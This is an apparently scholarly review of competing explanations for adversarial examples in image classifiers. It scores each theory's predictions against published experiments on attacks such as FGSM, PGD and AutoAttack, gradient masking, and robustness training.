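# How well the main explanations of adversarial examples have predicted what was found

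## Adversarial examples and how predictions about them are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, and the altered copy looks the same to a person but gets a different label from a classifier that labelled the original correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding such copies for every network they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich. Biggio and colleagues independently found the same weakness that year.

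Researchers still disagree about why these copies exist. They have attributed them to networks being too nonlinear, to networks being too linear, to scarce data, to high-dimensional geometry and to the way networks store what they learn. Each explanation implies something about what experiments should find. Testing the explanations requires a sound measure of robustness and some rules for deciding when a result counts.

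### Budgets and robust accuracy

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples using a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, a distance D and a number ε. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. Carlini and colleagues add that many papers also require f to classify x correctly. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the inputs within distance ε of x form a ball around it. The definition assumes that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows.

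For images, D is usually a norm of the difference between the two pictures. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values per image. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An L2 budget of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, lets an attacker change one value by half its range or all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, so robustness figures under the two budgets are not comparable.

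Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point in the surrounding norm ball. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls are a poor match for real attackers, but defend their use because a stated limit on perturbation size makes a robustness claim precise enough to disprove by experiment.

### Adversarial training

Standard training chooses the network's parameters θ to make the average loss L (a measure of error) small on natural inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside that average:

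min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand it. In practice the trainer computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the total change back into S if it has left, and repeats. This attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The trainer then performs an ordinary training step on the perturbed images.

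If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a very low loss would rule out adversarial examples around the training images. PGD can't guarantee this because it can stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

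### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attacks also tend to overestimate how large a change a model can withstand.

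*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed suite that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and maximise different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack was tested on 49 models from published defence papers and gave a lower robust accuracy than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13. The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

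AutoAttack's figure is still an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the best known figure for each model beside AutoAttack's. It covered more than 120 models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it. For some models, there is also a lower bound. For one network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so its figure is at most 0.64 points too high.

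Attacks that follow a network's gradients often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, where the gradients are zero, random or misleading. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's study was so confident in its answers that the gradient rounded to zero at nearly every pixel. Its accuracy appeared to be 79.67% under one gradient attack. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, was enough to give PGD usable gradients again, and the model's accuracy under the full suite of attacks was 40.22%. Another model's accuracy was 89.48% under the same single attack and 0.00% under the full suite.

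Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also describe signs of masked gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or an attacker without access to the network's internals doing better than one with full access. Another sign is an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit on how much it can change the image, since the attacker could then swap in a different picture.

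Gradient masking is as much a problem for testing theories as it is for security. Suppose a theory implies that a certain change will make networks robust, and robust accuracy under PGD rises after the change. If the change also masked the gradients, the prediction will look confirmed even though the network may be as fragile as before. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defence meant to break up networks' linearity.

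### The rival accounts

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, also suggested the first explanation. They described the examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom finds, and compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number but which a random draw would practically never hit. That would explain how a network can do well on a test set and still fail on images very close to almost every item in it. On MNIST, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with about one-sixteenth of that standard deviation left none.

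They did not commit to a cause. They called a network's output a highly nonlinear function of its input. Later papers, including *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), turned this into the claim that extreme nonlinearity creates the pockets. The 2016 paper also objects that the analogy does not explain how training would produce such pockets.

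Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need to be larger, and Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that they need more data. Gilmer and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry in the same year, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed them to useful but fragile features in 2019. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* and *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) both base their explanations on the data manifold, the low-dimensional region where natural images supposedly lie. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the cause might be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis pursued this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). *Feature Averaging* (2024)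 focuses on the training algorithm and the solutions it favours.

| Account | Year and early statement | Alleged cause | Main prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | 2013, Szegedy and colleagues | Improbable regions near every input; in later retellings, extreme nonlinearity | Random sampling seldom finds adversarial examples; they are isolated |
| Excessive linearity | 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues | Many tiny changes add up across a high-dimensional input | One gradient step fools most networks; more nonlinear models resist |
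| Too little capacity or data | 2017, Mądry and colleagues (capacity); 2018, Schmidt and colleagues (data) | Robust classification is a harder learning problem | Larger networks and more examples raise robust accuracy |
| High-dimensional geometry | 2018, Gilmer and colleagues | In many dimensions nearly every point lies close to some error | Any imperfect classifier is vulnerable, however trained |
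| Off the data manifold | 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*; 2021, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* | The decision boundary runs close to the manifold | Perturbations point away from natural data |
| Fragile but useful features | 2019, Ilyas and colleagues | Real patterns in the data that a small change can reverse | Training on perturbed, mislabelled images teaches a network to classify natural ones |
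| Superposition | 2022, Elhage and colleagues | Overlapping features interfere with one another | Less superposition means more robustness, and the reverse |
| Fragile solutions | 2024, *Feature Averaging* | Gradient descent favours fragile features | Training yields a fragile network even where a sturdier one exists |

None of these explanations is generally accepted. Gorton and Lewis wrote in August 2025 that there is "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism", and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents it as agreed that several causes contribute. Both papers argue for superposition, so they have a reason to describe the field as unsettled. The surveys of 2025 also suggest a lack of consensus, though less directly. In *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, Xu, Lu and Wang (2025) list four hypotheses in a table, *Theoretical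 hypotheses about adversarial examples*, without ranking them. The table omits the useful-features theory, which Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call widely accepted in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, though they argue that it overlooks a whole class of adversarial examples. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, do blame one cause, a mismatch between human and network decision-making, which they trace to current training methods.

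### Scoring a prediction

*The Dimpled Manifold Model* is too harsh in dismissing earlier explanations as qualitative ideas that yield nothing simple to test. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, predicted that radial basis function networks should resist attack. But the explanations differ a good deal in how easily their predictions could have turned out wrong, and a count of successes that ignored this would be misleading.

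A result counts most when the researchers who proposed an explanation predicted it before anyone ran the test. Publication dates don't always show whether they did, because a prediction and its confirmation may appear in the same paper. The order is clearer when another group tests the prediction later. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can explain six known facts about adversarial examples, such as the noise-like look of the perturbations. Researchers had reported all six before Elhage and colleagues published, so explaining them counts only slightly in superposition's favor.

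The score also depends on whether the account entails the result or is only compatible with it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that the geometric theorems apply to data distributions with strong concentration properties. Whether natural images have those properties is a separate question, so a fragile image classifier is compatible with the theorems but does not follow from them. Every account in the table was built to explain why adversarial examples exist, so their existence does not favour any account over the others. The test also has to be sound, with a stated budget, strong attacks and a check for masking.

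The possible verdicts are these:

- Confirmed: the authors stated the prediction in advance, it followed from the account, at least one rival made it less likely, and a sound test bore it out.
- Failed: the prediction followed from the account and a sound test found otherwise. Here it makes no difference who drew the prediction out, or when.
- Accommodated: the account fits the result, but someone made the connection only once the result was known.
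- Uninformative: the test was unsound, or the rivals expected the same outcome.
- Untested: nobody has run the experiment.

How much a result supports an account depends on how probable the result was under rival accounts. Suppose a result has probability 0.9 under account A and 0.3 under account B. Seeing it multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.9/0.3, or 3, so a reader who began at even odds should now give A three chances in four. If the result fails to appear, the ratio is 0.1/0.7 and the odds of A fall sevenfold. If the result also had probability 0.9 under B, seeing it would not change the odds. No account specifies these probabilities, so any numbers used are a matter of judgement.

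A weak attack makes a successful prediction weaker evidence. Suppose the predicted result is that a modified network is robust, which has probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, and the attack misses the adversarial examples in half the networks that have them. The network then passes the test with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 under A and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 under B. The ratio drops from 3 to about 1.5, and it would drop to 1 if the attack always missed.

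Gorton and Lewis argue in a footnote that a hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result even if someone can later devise another explanation. This is correct when the existing rival hypotheses made the result improbable, because the result then raises the odds of the successful hypothesis against them. An explanation devised afterwards has not yet been tested on a prediction of its own.

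We can already score the pocket account's prediction that adversarial examples are isolated. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest point to each at which a network changes its answer. They then searched for the nearest such point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through 50 directions. The boundary usually stayed close along random mixtures of those directions, and its distance from the image grew slowly and smoothly as they mixed in more. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, which contradicts the prediction.

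So the claim that adversarial examples are isolated failed, though it was an interpretation of the 2013 paper and Szegedy and colleagues never put it in those words. They did write that random sampling around an image seldom finds adversarial examples. That claim still holds, because Paiton and colleagues used an attack to choose their 50 directions, and a random change to all 3,072 values puts on average less than 2% of its squared length into them. The version that attributes adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity does worst, and the evidence against it dates from 2013. Szegedy and colleagues had also attacked a plain linear classifier of MNIST digits. Reducing its accuracy to zero took an average distortion of 0.062, barely more than the 0.058 needed for a network with two hidden layers.

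## The view that networks are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the fact that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples. They argued that a model is vulnerable if its input has many values and it adds up its responses to all of them, even if its decision boundary isn't contorted.

### How small changes add up

A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results, which gives the output w·x. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and to lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. This perturbation is η = ε sign(w), and it moves the output by

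w·η = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is ε however large n is, but the shift in the output grows with n.

With the usual budget of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01, the output can shift by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it can shift by about 47.

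Random changes of the same size do far less, because they mostly cancel out. If each value goes up or down by ε with equal probability, and the weights are of similar size, the typical shift is about ε × m × √n. That is 0.017 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.12 for the larger photograph. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also proved that, for linear classifiers under the L2 norm, random noise must be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √n to change the classification. This fits the gap between noise and attack that Szegedy and colleagues had already measured, so it counts only as accommodation.

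Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues held that they come close, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. If the resulting network is nearly linear around an image, the best attack on a linear model should also work on the network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to the image and takes one step:

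η = ε sign(∇ₓ J)

They called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

### Whether larger images make networks more vulnerable

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the attack works only if the shift is large compared with the unperturbed output w·x, which is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n grows, the shift and the output both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant.

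Tanay and Griffin checked this with linear support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary and the widest possible margin. They trained one SVM to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at the original MNIST size of 28 by 28 pixels, and another on digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

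They also constructed a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. They used images of 100 by 100 pixels in which the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right about the same weight. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which anyone would notice. This refutes the 2014 paper's strongest claim, that linear behaviour in many dimensions is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", but does not refute its milder claim that a linear model can have them.

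In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) kept the argument but corrected its arithmetic. Before training, engineers normally give a unit random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. The average weight m then shrinks as 1/√n, and ε × m × n grows only as √n. The photograph in the example above has 49 times as many values as the CIFAR-10 image, so its average weight would be about 0.0014 instead of 0.01, and the shift would be about 6.7 instead of 47. The unperturbed output stays about the same size under this scheme, so the ratio that concerned Tanay and Griffin does increase. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for untrained fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, almost regardless of how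 the layers are arranged.

The proof does not cover trained networks, so they ran an experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size. The L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of its absolute values) grew in proportion to √n. This norm determines how much a very small L-infinity attack raises the loss, and vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training weakened this trend and, when strong enough, removed it.

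Enlarging the images made the networks more vulnerable but not the SVMs. The SVMs were probably unaffected because they learned much the same smooth pattern at both sizes, roughly an average 3 minus an average 7, and their output on unperturbed images grew along with their response to the attack. The networks seem to have kept more of their random initialization. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, a network's gradients tend to return to the kind it had before training.

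The prediction that vulnerability grows in proportion to n therefore failed. The experiment confirmed the corrected prediction, growth with √n, for networks with standard training, though its attacks changed each pixel by only 0.08% of the pixel's range, about a fortieth of 8/255. On a 12-class set of real photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, adversarially trained networks achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness with the full images than with shrunken copies, so large images are not harmful in themselves.

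### One-step attacks, broad regions and ensembles

If networks are nearly linear, a single FGSM step should fool most of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ε = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1, measured on preprocessed pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. De Alfaro's *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) later reported that one step of 0.3 cut a ReLU network's accuracy on MNIST from 98.62% to 1.98%.

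The results confirm this prediction. The pocket view gave no reason to expect that a straight step, chosen from the slope at the starting point, would end in an error. A weak attack cannot explain the result. But the MNIST steps were at least eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and a step that long can succeed even if the network is far from linear along the way.

The argument also implies that training on random noise should do little to protect a network from attack, since noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on images with uniform noise up to ε. These networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Training a maxout network on FGSM examples reduced the error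 rate to 17.9%.

The linear view also predicts that a network's errors should fill broad regions, because in a nearly linear model a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient and enough length to cause an error. For one MNIST digit, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the network's ten class scores as they varied ε. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is weak evidence because it covers only one digit and one direction. The measurements by Paiton and colleagues are much better, and they confirm the prediction. However, they favour the linear view only over the pocket view, since a decision boundary that runs close to the data for some other reason would also produce broad regions of error.

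Some researchers had suspected that each network has its own quirks and that averaging several networks would cancel them. The linear view predicts that averaging should barely help, because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged them. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the images when the attack targeted all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. The second figure is stronger evidence, because a perturbation made for one network could easily have failed against the other eleven. These results confirm the prediction, at least for ensembles whose members share the same design. Other explanations also predict this outcome if they hold that networks learn similar things from the same data.

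### Tests of more nonlinear models

The riskiest prediction was that more nonlinear models would resist attack. The 2014 paper used the radial basis function (RBF) network as its example. An RBF unit responds strongly only when the input is close to a stored centre, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights.

Under the FGSM attack at ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unperturbed digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when they are fooled. A separate test on random noise supports this. A maxout network assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the noise images, and the RBF network did so for none. But robust accuracy doesn't depend on confidence,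 and the RBF network's was at most 44.6%. It was probably lower, since FGSM is designed for models that are close to linear.

Shallow RBF networks also generalise poorly, so a test of the prediction required deep ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train several, but every model nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

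Fawzi and colleagues avoided the training problem by using SVMs, which can draw curved boundaries and still train reliably. They attributed vulnerability to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. In their main illustration, a classifier must tell images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal one, and the vertical ones are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier can get every image right, but only by using the difference in brightness, which a tiny change is enough to reverse. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead.

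They then compared five SVMs on real images scaled to length 1. The table gives each SVM's test error and the average L2 length of the smallest perturbation they found that changed its classification.

| Classifier | Digits 4 and 5: error | Smallest change | Airplanes and automobiles: error | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
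| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The prediction did well on digits. The narrow RBF classifier withstood changes four times as large as the linear classifier did. Those changes were nearly half as large as the average distance between a digit and the closest example of the other class, which was 0.72. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the corresponding distance was 0.39, changes a small fraction of that size fooled every classifier, and nonlinearity made almost no difference. The photographs therefore gave the prediction no support. Fawzi and colleagues suggested that photographs might need still more flexible classifiers or better training, which may be right.

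Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, found a way to train deep RBF networks. They put RBF units on top of an ordinary two-layer ReLU network and used a loss that pulls each image towards the centre of its own class and pushes it away from the other centres. The network can reject an image that is too far from every centre. Without rejection, it reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST.

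They attacked the RBF network and an ordinary network using 100 test digits, aiming at each of the nine wrong answers in turn. FGSM succeeded for an average of 1.8 wrong answers per digit against the ordinary network and 0.79 against the RBF network, whose refusal threshold was set to keep accuracy on clean digits at 98%. An iterated version of the attack succeeded more often against the RBF network, for 3.93 wrong answers per digit compared with 1.03 for the ordinary network, though it had to distort the images much more. Adding random noise during training and refusing more often brought the RBF network's figure down to 0.03. The most powerful attack they used often succeeded against both networks, but it needed changes about one and a half times as large for the RBF network. These results give the linearity view modest support, because the test was small, used default attack settings and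 set no fixed limit on the size of the changes, and because the layers below the RBF units were as linear as those of any other network.

De Alfaro described his paper as a long answer to the suggestions of Goodfellow and colleagues, and he made every layer nonlinear. In his networks, a unit's output depends only on the input value furthest from its stored centre, after scaling. Many small changes can't add up within such a unit, so n in the formula is effectively 1. With true gradients, training reached only about 86% accuracy on MNIST, because a unit's output is almost flat away from its centres. When De Alfaro replaced the true gradients with artificial ones that fade more slowly, accuracy rose to about 97%.

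These networks kept 93% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, but that figure is uninformative about the linear view because PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. The same attack left an ordinary ReLU network with 67% accuracy, while a simple iterated version of FGSM reduced that network to 0.06%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for about two-thirds of the images. De Alfaro also noted that the gradient near a valid image offers little information about where his networks' adversarial examples lie, so the flatness that makes these networks hard to train also hinders gradient-based attacks on them.

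Thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow helped to design, received a much harder test. It breaks up linearity at the input by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness then either has no effect or flips an entry, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around this by using a smooth approximation of the encoding when they computed gradients. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 50% to 0%, and from 80% to 30% for a version that also used adversarial training. That is well below the 46% that the network of Mądry and colleagues kept with adversarial training alone.

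The prediction failed for thermometer encoding. Someone who holds the linear view could fairly reply that the network behind the encoding still adds up thousands of entries, so the defence never removed the real cause. But that also means nobody in this line of work has shown a thoroughly nonlinear network withstanding strong attacks on photographs, so the prediction is still untested for deep networks of that kind.

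### How linear networks are along an attack

These experiments all tested consequences of linearity, while *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured linearity directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and a new piece begins wherever a unit switches on or off. The paper's algorithm finds every such point along a straight line through the input space exactly, without sampling.

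The line from a test image to its FGSM adversarial example crossed many of the network's linear pieces. If the network were linear in that neighbourhood, the whole line would lie in one piece. The line also tended to cross more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction from the same image. In one set of networks with standard training, the median ratio of attack-direction to random-direction crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

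Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that this test was too strict. A curve made of many short pieces can still be almost straight, and the 2014 argument requires only that the gradient stay roughly constant. So they compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, with the gradients in the pieces along the line, and found an average error above 250%. They concluded that their results falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

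They are right to rule out exact linearity and a nearly constant gradient, but approximate linearity in a looser sense is harder to rule out. The total rise in the loss depends only on the average slope in the direction of the attack, and the gradient can change a great deal without making that average small. If the gradient kept its direction but tripled in length during the step, it would end up differing from its starting value by 200%, yet the step would raise the loss more than the linear calculation predicted. The success of FGSM implies that the slope at the starting point is usually a good enough guide, even if it's a poor estimate of the slope further on.

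The linear approximation works much better at smaller budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods, including gradient penalties and adversarial training, and attacked them with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. Vulnerability followed the average size of the gradient almost exactly, whichever method was used. Penalising the gradient at the unperturbed image gave about the same balance of accuracy and vulnerability as training against multi-step PGD attacks. If curvature had mattered much, PGD training should have given a better balance. But 0.5% is about a sixth of the usual budget of 8/255, so this result doesn't show whether the approximation holds there.

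### Making networks more linear

Sotoudeh and Thakur's other finding is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are too linear. Networks trained to be robust, either with PGD or with DiffAI, which trains on provable bounds, were more linear than ordinary networks, with up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not tell whether the linearity caused the robustness, the robustness caused the linearity, or something else caused both.

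Experiments that change linearity directly can help test this view. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (*Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, 2018) found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around images. They then trained without adversarial examples, instead penalising curvature, measured as the squared difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short step away. Qin and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, 2019) searched the ε-ball around each image for the point where the loss departs furthest from its linear approximation. They penalised that departure and the slope of the loss towards that point.

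The curvature penalty and the local-linearity penalty both produce networks that are more linear and more robust. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the curvature penalty gives about 38% robust accuracy and the local-linearity penalty about 53%, compared with 44% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Gradient masking probably does not explain this robustness, because AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients and because a smoother loss makes gradient attacks easier. The linear view failed on this point, since these networks should have become more fragile if excessive linearity near the data were the cause of adversarial examples.

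Linearity and steepness are different properties. If each input can change by at most ε, the worst perturbation changes a linear function with weights w by ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), so the function is robust if that sum is small. Linearity then helps, because it stops the slope from growing as the attacker moves away from the image. A small gradient at the image offers little protection if the loss curves sharply upwards nearby.

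Goodfellow and colleagues had part of this idea in 2014. They pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can be constant around each training example and still give different outputs for different examples. Such a network is flat near the data but strongly nonlinear over the whole input space. They end their paper by calling for models whose behaviour is "more locally stable", which describes the later robust networks better than "more nonlinear" does.

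The evidence still supports the claim that networks with standard training are too steep. Their responses to thousands of tiny changes add up, the gradient at an image usually points towards an error, and for very small perturbations the size of the gradient predicts how vulnerable a network will be. This explains well how attacks work, but not why training produces such steep networks when flatter ones exist. One clue, from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, is that as training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, with a wider gap for larger inputs. The networks were learning to be flat only around the examples they had seen. Schmidt and colleagues had reported a similar gap for adversarially trained networks and attributed it to a shortage of data, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues thought that new kinds of network might be needed instead.

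## The view that robustness needs more data, larger models or more computation

An adversarially trained network can resist attacks on nearly all its training images and still fail on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Under attack, their wide residual network, a common type of deep image classifier, classified all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, compared with about 87% of the test images when they were unperturbed. On MNIST, the same method gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images might be too few.

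### Two Gaussian clouds

To show that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning, they analysed a very simple problem. Each example is a list of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers are

x = yθ + noise

where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. The noise in each coordinate is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ = c × d^(1/4) for a small constant c. The coordinates of θ are typically about 1 in size, so when d is large the noise drowns the signal in any single coordinate, but all the coordinates together still identify the class.

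One example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner uses w = yx as its weights and labels a new input by the sign of its dot product with w. The signal contributes about d to this dot product and the noise about σ²√d, which equals c²d. If c is small enough, the error rate is below 1%.

Because the classifier is linear, an attacker can lower its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on a single example leaves noise of about σ in each of the d weights, so the sum is about σd, and the attack succeeds once ε exceeds roughly 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack then fails if εσ/√n is small, which requires n to be of order ε²σ², or ε²√d.

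Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging this many examples, times a constant, keeps the robust error below 1% for budgets up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples. For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring the logarithm. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55. That figure leaves out the constants and the factor ε², which is at most 1/16 here, so it doesn't predict how many more photographs CIFAR-10 needs.

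The proof of the lower bound constructs an attack. Given n examples, the best estimate of θ is some vector z, and as far as any learner can tell, new inputs from the two classes follow distributions of the same shape, centred on z and −z. The attacker subtracts z from inputs in the first class and adds it to inputs in the second. Both distributions are then centred on zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. The attack is allowed if no coordinate of z exceeds ε in absolute value. This holds when n is small, because the best estimate from a few noisy examples stays close to zero. Since z depends only on the data, the same perturbation works against every classifier trained on them. This fits the finding that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, but that finding was already known, so it counts only as accommodation.

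The model also conflicts with the view that networks are too linear. In the model, a linear classifier is close to the best possible, and a nonlinear one would reduce the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Thresholding on MNIST

In the paper's second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, as in a black-and-white image. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). Again, one example suffices for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robustness. But a learner can undo any attack with ε below 1 by rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1. With rounding, one example is enough to keep the robust error below 1%.

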